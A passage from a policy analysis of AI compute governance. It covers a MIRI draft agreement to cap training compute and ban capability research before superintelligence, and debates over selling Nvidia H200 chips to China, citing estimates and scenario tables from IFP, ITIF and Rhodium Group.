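All these adjustments respond to better methods after someone has found them. Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, would restrict the search itself. They want to prevent superintelligence until researchers can make it safe, and they define it as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Besides capping training runs at 10^24 FLOP, their draft agreement requires owners to put any cluster larger than 16 H100e in a monitored facility. It also prohibits research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or make the agreement harder to verify.

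The paper gives three reasons for the research ban. First, steady algorithmic progress would make any fixed compute cap ineffective and eventually let people train dangerous models on consumer computers. Second, progress can come in jumps that leave no time to lower the cap. By one estimate the paper cites, the Transformer reduced the compute required 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Third, a completely different approach to AI might need very little compute.

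Barnett found in 2025 that eight H100s would have been enough for about half of past innovations. Because the draft agreement would leave clusters twice that size unmonitored, this finding strengthens the case that a compute limit alone would not stop such research. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that governments would probably need some research limits to restrain AI progress for more than a few months. If a government instead relied on a falling cap for two years, it could probably keep up with progress of threefold a year, but at 60-fold a year it would have to lower the cap 3,600-fold, which no inspection system could enforce.

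The ban would greatly hinder science because the same methods serve many purposes. Google researchers, for example, introduced the Transformer in a paper on translating languages. Scher and colleagues would exempt uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, and hope to keep the ban narrow. But training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only approved methods, so a hospital team would need permission to try a new method on a model that large.

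Enforcement would also restrict researchers' freedom. Governments would identify the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do this work, interview them and protect those who reported violations. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. That argument is convincing only to someone who already thinks that superintelligence is likely and that its makers might be able to control it.

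Verification may be the hardest part, because ideas leave little physical evidence, while chips are large and expensive and use a lot of electricity. Each country would have to satisfy its rivals that it had no secret programme, including at military sites. Inspectors from both the United States and China would approve every monitored training run on site, with access to all its code and data. Companies and armies would be reluctant to give them that access. There are few expert researchers, so others might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret project. But AI systems already do some of this research, and if they do most of it, inspectors can't rely on interviews with human staff.

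Barnett does not recommend imposing these restrictions today, but *The Closing Window* calls for governments to track chips, develop ways to monitor them and learn what AI companies are building, so that stronger limits remain possible. These steps would also be useful for ordinary export controls, but a ban on research would not, because a government that only wants to stay ahead of a rival would be stopping its own scientists too.

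### Selling chips to keep a rival dependent

Some people in the United States, including Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang according to Rhodium Group, think that selling chips to China would serve American interests better than withholding them. They argue that every chip Nvidia sells takes money and experience away from Huawei and gives Nvidia revenue to spend on better chips. Chinese developers also keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, which makes switching harder, and Washington can threaten to cut off supply later. The extra orders that Chinese suppliers received after the controls give this reasoning some support.

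IFP rejects the argument because Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, so American chips would add to China's supply without replacing Huawei's. It also argues that Beijing would reserve part of the market for domestic chips whatever Washington sold. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), IFP estimated that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much new compute as China in 2026. Unlimited sales of the H200 would reduce this to about 1.3 to 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and on how widely American companies used the faster 4-bit arithmetic of Nvidia's newer chips.

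Washington's approval of H200 sales partly tested both positions. By May 2026 Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but Beijing held back most imports. *The Information* reported that Chinese officials told companies in July they could have limited quantities for training but should prefer domestic chips for inference. The total might be fewer than 200,000. The first deliveries followed in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) says each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips, but most of that allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia then stopped shipping and gave no reason, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026).

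An exporter can't make a country dependent on its chips if that country's government refuses to let companies buy many. By favoring domestic chips for inference, Beijing also protects Huawei's main market while using American chips where Huawei is weakest. IFP was right that Beijing would protect domestic demand, but it expected Chinese restrictions on Nvidia chips to be short-lived or limited. Because the restrictions lasted, Washington's decision added much less to Chinese compute than unlimited sales would have. Beijing could still change its mind. If there are 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, releasing them would add about two thirds as much compute as Huawei's 2026 output.

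Chinese companies are more willing to depend on American technology than their government is. They pay triple the old price for H200 servers, and several relied on rented Nvidia chips until the November rule. Moonshot's warning that its release schedule could double in length suggests that this dependence gave Washington leverage. But a threat to cut off supply works only if Washington is willing to carry it out, and companies that have lost access once have more reason to find another supplier.

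Lost revenue is a separate argument for selling. In ITIF's model of a complete break with the Chinese market, American chip companies lose about 24% of their revenue, cut research spending by $14 billion and support 80,000 fewer jobs in the industry. These figures cover every kind of chip and greatly overstate the cost of controlling AI chips alone. ITIF's mildest case is closer. In it, companies lose 10% of their Chinese revenue, or $7.7 billion a year, and cut research spending by about $1 billion. Nvidia's licensed sales to China reached an annual rate of $9.6 billion in the quarter before they stopped. The loss is smaller if Nvidia can sell the same production to someone else, which is likely while demand for AI chips exceeds supply.

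Rhodium Group compared the two strategies in December 2026. In its first scenario, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent compute through large American cloud companies. In its second, the US government enforces the controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws permission to export the H200. The table shows the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese companies.

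| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals through American companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium Group thinks a muddled path between the two scenarios is most likely, partly because officials fear Chinese retaliation. It considers closing off smuggling and unregulated rentals essential in both, since a deal to rent compute through American companies would have little effect if Chinese companies could get the same chips elsewhere.

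By 2030, Chinese production matters about as much as American policy. If production is weak, enforcement makes the ratio 3.4 times as large as it would be under a deal. That difference equals about six months of growth if effective compute grows tenfold a year. It falls to less than three months if production is strong.

These figures can also be used to roughly test the claim that tighter controls would backfire by speeding up Chinese chipmaking. Suppose that a deal left Chinese production weak and strict enforcement made it strong. The 2030 ratio would then be five under either policy, but enforcement would have given the United States a larger advantage in 2027. The case for selling would then depend on the years after 2030, when strict enforcement would have left China with a much larger chip industry and little need for American chips.
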